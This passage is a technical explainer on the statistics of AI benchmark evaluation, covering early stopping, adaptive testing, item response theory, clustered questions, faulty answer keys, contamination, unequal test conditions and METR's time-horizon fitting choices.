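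All these figures assume that each question is a random draw from the benchmark. Many benchmarks list their questions by subject or from easy to hard. If a model scores 50% overall but has a 95% chance on each of the first nine questions, it will get all nine right and pass 63% of the time. The evaluator should shuffle the questions before the test. When many long agentic tasks run at once, the quick ones finish first, so the evaluator should update the ratio in the shuffled order, even if that means waiting for a slow task.

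Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval instead of using Wald's limits produces too many false results. Suppose an evaluator plans 200 questions, checks the 95% interval after every 20, and stops as soon as it excludes 50%. If the model's true score is exactly 50%, the evaluator will report a difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%. With 20 checks instead of ten, the rate is about 25%, and with no limit on the number of questions, a false result is eventually certain. Requiring the score to differ from 50% by about 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96 at each of the ten checks brings the rate back to 5%.

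*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, also concludes that early stopping needs a valid sequential rule. It adds that telling similar models apart may take almost the full benchmark, and that testing in stages can take longer even when it uses fewer questions.

### Tests that adapt to the model

Adaptive tests use each answer to choose the next question. The evaluator estimates the model's ability from its answers so far, asks the unused question that is most informative at that ability level, and updates the estimate with the new answer. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.

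Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six language models during training. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models, then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of the six models on six benchmarks. They measured how much the results jumped from one version to the next, and how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill.

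| Method | Average error in predicted rank, 10 questions | The same, 500 questions | Variation between versions, 10 questions | The same, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage score | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, the ability estimate, which accounts for question difficulty, produced most of the improvement in rank predictions. Choosing the questions adaptively reduced the variation.

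Hofmann and colleagues also let the test stop once the standard error of the ability estimate fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. For one model, this took about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through. Stopping at a fixed standard error is less risky than stopping at a significant result, because the standard error depends much less on whether the model has been lucky or unlucky so far. But this is not precise enough to rank neighbouring models. With a standard error equal to the gap, two independent estimates would put the models in the right order only about 76% of the time. Detecting the gap with the usual power would take about 16 times as much information.

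Adaptive tests can save even more on agentic benchmarks, where each task is expensive to run. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) replayed the published results of 166 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, using four fifths of the agents to estimate task difficulties and the rest to test the method. With 25 adaptively chosen tasks, the estimated score differed from the agent's score on all 500 tasks by an average of 3.2 points. The error was 4.8 points with 25 random tasks and the same ability-based scoring, and 7.0 points with the raw percentage on 25 random tasks. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, the scoring and the adaptive choice of tasks each reduced the error about as much as doubling the number of tasks would.

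The ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full benchmark, compared with 0.95 for random tasks. A high correlation is easy to get here because the agents' scores ranged widely, from 0.4% to 79.2%. The average error of 3.2 points is far too large to separate the leading agents, which even the full 500 tasks cannot reliably rank.

For a fixed threshold, matching questions to the model's ability can be inefficient. It gives a precise estimate of how far a strong model is above the threshold, when the evaluator only needs to know that it is above. It is more efficient to draw questions at the threshold's difficulty and apply Wald's test. A model with a 95% chance of answering each of these questions correctly would pass after about ten of them.

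Adaptive testing also makes results harder to compare. Ling and colleagues note that models take different paths through the questions, so other researchers need a complete log to reproduce a test. Evaluators also lose the benefit of a direct paired comparison when two models answer different questions. Even on the same questions, two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they miss questions with different discriminations, a result that *Position* (2025) describes as easy to misinterpret. An evaluator who sets a threshold as a percentage needs to convert the ability estimate back to a percentage.

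### When the fitted difficulties are wrong

Selecting questions, estimating ability and running adaptive tests all depend on earlier models' results, which may be scarce. Estimating a question's difficulty from several models is the same problem as estimating a model's ability from several questions. With 12 models exactly at the question's level and one run each, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is at best 2/√12, or 0.58 units, and with 100 such models it is 0.20.

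Misplacing a question by 0.58 units reduces its information by only about 8%. Errors in discrimination matter more because discrimination is squared in the formula for information. Selecting the questions with the highest estimated discrimination tends to favor those whose estimates are too high by chance, so the test will seem more precise than it is.

In the Stanford course project *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, Ramprasath fitted six benchmarks on 42 to 91 models each and found discriminations above 100 for a few questions. At that level, the chance of success on a question would rise from 5% to 95% within 0.06 units of ability, so the estimates are more likely a sign of unstable fitting. A selection of 28 MMLU questions reproduced the full ranking with a correlation above 0.95, but it was tested on the same models used to produce the estimates.

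*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four fitting methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. The traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. According to Bulut, the study found that 30 models were too few to estimate the questions' properties well.

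Other results are more encouraging. In Bulut's simulations, with about 27 or 54 agents per leaderboard, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But Bulut drew the abilities from a bell curve and did not estimate discriminations, which makes the task easier. Sun and colleagues used only 12 models for most of their benchmarks, with up to 32 runs per question, and found that the difficulties changed little when they left out one model at a time. But the extra runs don't measure how a different kind of model would do on the same questions.

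A large set of earlier models can mislead too, if they are all weaker than the new one. In the SWE-bench data, every agent failed the same 27 of the 500 tasks, so the results can't show which of those 27 are hardest. Hofmann and colleagues warn that an adaptive test would quickly give a new record-breaking model questions like these and then have no good way to choose among them. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions but solve hard ones, and recommend refitting regularly with results from newer models.

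An evaluator can check a test made of selected questions by adding questions drawn at random from the full benchmark. A model's average score on the random questions estimates its full-benchmark score without relying on fitted question difficulties. With 100 random questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so this check can catch a large error in the selected test's estimate but not an error of 2 or 3 points.

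## Errors that more questions do not remove

The calculations so far assume that questions are independent, that answers are marked correctly and that the models being compared take the test under the same conditions. When one of these assumptions fails, extra questions reduce the error more slowly than the square-root rule predicts, or not at all.

### Questions that come in groups

Questions about the same reading passage are related, because a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get several of them wrong. Statisticians call such a group of questions a cluster. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a correction to the usual one. For every two questions in the same cluster, the evaluator takes the distance of each result from the average score, multiplies the two distances and adds up the products:

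clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ).

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the results on two different questions in one cluster, and s̄ is the average score. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. If all results within a cluster are identical, the cluster counts as a single question.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

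| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / usual SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H, reading | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives about a third as much information. Evaluators can correct the earlier sample sizes by multiplying them by the square of the ratio. For example, detecting a 5-point excess over a 50% threshold takes 785 independent questions, but about 2,800 questions like those in MGSM.

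Adding questions to existing clusters soon stops helping. MGSM has each problem in ten languages, and its ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between results on two versions of the same problem. With 100 versions of each problem, the benchmark would have 25,000 questions but would be only as precise as one with about 870 independent questions. Adding 56 new problems, each in the ten existing languages, would help as much.

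For a paired comparison, the evaluator applies the same correction to the differences between the two models' results. Pairing cancels the effect of passages that are hard for both models, but passages that suit one model better than the other still affect the differences.

### A ceiling on the effective number of questions

Questions can be weakly related even if they share no passage. Two models with the same general ability in mathematics may differ in geometry, and the one that is better at geometry will tend to do better than expected on every geometry question. Suppose each result has variance v and every pair of results has correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n results is then

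(1/n²) × ( n × v + n(n − 1) × ρv ) = (v/n) × ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ ).

With independent questions, it would be v/n. The n related questions are therefore worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 93 | 556 | 1,111 | 1,250 |
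| 0.002 | 83 | 334 | 476 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |

An exploratory calculation from 2026 estimated ρ for Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. It fitted an item response formula to the results of 70 models on about 1,000 questions, then measured how strongly the models' departures from their predicted results were correlated. The best estimate of ρ was about 0.0008, which puts the ceiling near 1,260 questions. At that ceiling, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a test could not reliably detect that a model exceeds a threshold by less than about 4 points, however many such questions it used.

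That ceiling is very uncertain. Two other methods gave about 520 and 750 on the same data, and the formula assumes that all questions are equally informative, which the author admits is false. The author warns that a random subset of 200 questions is too small to estimate ρ well. Such subsets gave an estimate of 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010, which is consistent with ceilings from 400 to 2,000, so a developer can't work out the ceiling from a small pilot before paying for the full benchmark.

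The ceiling also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the evaluator draws each question independently from one fixed pool, enough questions will bring the score as close as desired to the model's average over that pool. The ceiling applies when the evaluator uses the score to measure something broader, such as general mathematical ability, and the model has strengths that that ability doesn't predict.

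An uneven mix of subjects causes a similar problem. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a school science test that also covers physics, chemistry and geography. When they removed questions that models treated as near-duplicates, scores changed significantly on uneven benchmarks but stayed about the same on even ones. Doubling an uneven benchmark with the same mix of subjects would make its average score more precise, but the score would still be weighted towards the same subjects.

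### The floor under a fixed error

A fixed error doesn't shrink at all. Suppose a fault in the test moves a model's measured score by B points and would move it equally far on a larger test of the same kind. The typical total error is then

√( SE² + B² ).

The table shows the effect of a fixed error of 2 points on a score near 50%.

| Questions | Standard error | Total error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true score |
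|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.4 points | 93% |
| 625 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 83% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 2.2 points | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 2% |

With 625 questions, the sampling error is as large as the fixed error. Increasing the number of questions sixteenfold, to 10,000, reduces the total error only from 2.8 to 2.1 points. The confidence interval also becomes more misleading, because it narrows around the wrong score. If the fixed error raises scores, a model whose true score is exactly 50% would "pass" a 50% threshold about half the time with 2,500 questions and almost always with 10,000.

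### Wrong answer keys and broken tasks

Popular benchmarks contain enough faulty questions to cause errors much larger than 2 points. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The company FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, peer-reviewed research directly contradicts the official answers to 29% of the text-only questions (95% interval ±3.7 points).

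Even careful developers can badly underestimate how many of their problems contain errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark.

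Coding benchmarks have a different weakness, because the hidden tests that decide whether a repair is correct can be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%.

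OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates about 30% of the benchmark is faulty.

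Broken tasks don't always lower scores. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of those. One possible reason is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs. This was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%. The net error in a score is therefore usually smaller than the share of faulty questions, and can go in either direction.

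### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model saw the questions or answers during training. The model's score then partly reflects memory, and adding more questions from the same public source won't correct this error. OpenAI noticed the problem on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points in total, that the company considered almost impossible.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about every task, changing its approach over as many as 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the repair and the description for one task after receiving only its identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points each model gained as a result, so an evaluator can't subtract the effect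 from their scores.

### Unequal test conditions

Scores on agentic tests also depend on the computers the tests run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when only the limits on computing resources, such as memory, were changed. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

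With strict resource limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of problems with the computing environment. At three times the recommended resources, the rate fell to 2.1%, but the change in score was within what chance would explain, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points, while these failures fell by only 1.6 points. The agent could use methods that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models start by installing such packages, while others write the mathematics themselves, so which models succeed depends partly on the memory limit.

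The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score rose by 1.54 points with five times as much memory, on 227 problems with ten runs each. That difference could be partly chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found standard deviations of more than 1.5 points between repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified, even at temperature zero. If run-to-run chance was similar in Anthropic's experiment, 1.54 points is about one and a half standard errors, although the score rose steadily as memory increased.

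Differences in tools and instructions can have far larger effects. In early results on FrontierMath, o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems when OpenAI tested it with a Python tool, but only 11% with Epoch AI's software, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Developers also sometimes leave out tasks that their systems can't run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A score of 70% on those 477 could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

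### Which errors matter for which job

Errors in the answer key usually do more harm to a threshold test than to a ranking. Suppose 10% of the key's answers are wrong, the errors are unrelated to difficulty, and models never give the key's wrong answers. Measured scores are then, on average, 90% of true scores. A model with a true score of 54% averages 48.6%, so a large enough test would place it below a 50% threshold. It would still rank ahead of a model with a true score of 52%, which averages 46.8%. The gap between them shrinks only from 2 points to 1.8, though detecting the smaller gap takes about a quarter more questions.

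The cancellation is less complete on real benchmarks, because models don't all lose the same number of points. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined benchmarks in which models answer questions about images and the official scoring rejects some acceptable answers. Correcting the scoring raised four models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points on one benchmark and by 3.4 to 6.1 points on another. These gains differed between models by up to about 3 points, but the ranking changed on only two of the benchmarks, where in each case two neighbouring models swapped places. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions in which correcting the questions and reference answers also changed the ranking of methods.

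Faulty questions affect rankings most near the top of the scale. Leading models that score about 80% on SWE-bench Verified each fail roughly 100 tasks, and OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks. So much of the difference between two such models may come from which faulty tasks each one passes. Contamination can also distort the ranking, unless all the models gained equally from it.

Unequal test conditions, by contrast, do the most harm to close rankings. Detecting a 2-point gap between two models near 50% takes about 4,900 questions, but giving only one of them unlimited resources could move its score by 6 points on a test of any length. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic benchmarks until the test conditions are public and matched. Its results at the extremes of resource limits suggest that even a 5-point lead can be doubtful if the limits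 are unknown.

A threshold test involves only one model, so better hardware can't favor a rival, and the evaluator can specify the test conditions as part of the threshold. A model 20 points above the threshold would pass at either end of Anthropic's 6-point range. The conditions matter more if the model is close to the threshold or if the threshold was set using tests with different settings.

A fault does more harm to an estimate of when models cross the threshold if it affects only the older or only the newer models, because it changes the trend's slope as well as the crossing date. If scores rise by 2 points a month, a change in resources that adds 6 points looks like three months of progress.

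### When the analysis changes the answer

The choice of curve can also matter as much as the number of tasks. METR reported in March 2026 that using other reasonable curves lowered its 50% time horizons for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Strong models occasionally fail very short tasks, but METR's standard curve implies that they almost never do. The curve can only fit these failures by becoming shallower, which also makes it fall more slowly on long tasks and cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

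Errors in the human task times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Many of the tasks that look longest therefore probably have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction reduces those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

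The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because of its high scores on five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised these five. METR suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

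If time horizons double every 131 days, a 35% reduction in a horizon is equivalent to nearly three months of progress. METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, and most of the alternative estimates lie inside its wide intervals. But as those intervals narrow, the choice of curve will matter relatively more. For Opus 4.6, reducing the sampling uncertainty to the size of a 35% change would take about nine times as many tasks. New long tasks would help with both the sampling uncertainty and the sensitivity to the choice of curve.

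### Checks for each fault

An evaluator can check whether related questions are a problem by comparing the clustered standard error with the usual one. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. Questions that don't share a passage can still be related if they come from the same template or software project.

Most audits of answer keys start with questions that strong models get wrong. *Jais 3* notes that this misses faults in questions where all the chosen models' answers match the key. An evaluator should therefore also check a random sample of all questions. If 59 randomly chosen questions contain no faults, the share of faulty questions is probably below 5%, by the same calculation as for rare failures.

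Item response theory can help choose which questions to check first. For example, a question that strong models fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer in the key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 81% of the questions the method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

The same audit found a possible sign of contamination. One reward model, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the labels the method flagged as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. Exposure to the answers could make a model agree with wrong labels, but knowledge of the subject would not. A more direct check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls. But with 200 old and 200 new questions and scores near 50%, this check reliably detects only falls of about 14 points or more.

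An evaluator can check the test conditions by rerunning a model that has a published score. A large difference from that score means the settings don't match, although a small one may be chance. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It also suggests running tests on several days, because success rates seem to vary with the time of day. Recording crashes separately from wrong answers shows how many failures come from the infrastructure.

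An evaluator can check the effect of analysis choices by fitting several reasonable formulas and seeing whether the verdict changes. METR also tested how well each formula predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The formula that predicted best gave all models the same slope, and it implies a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of 12. Both estimates are above a four-hour threshold, but only the 12-hour estimate is above a ten-hour one.
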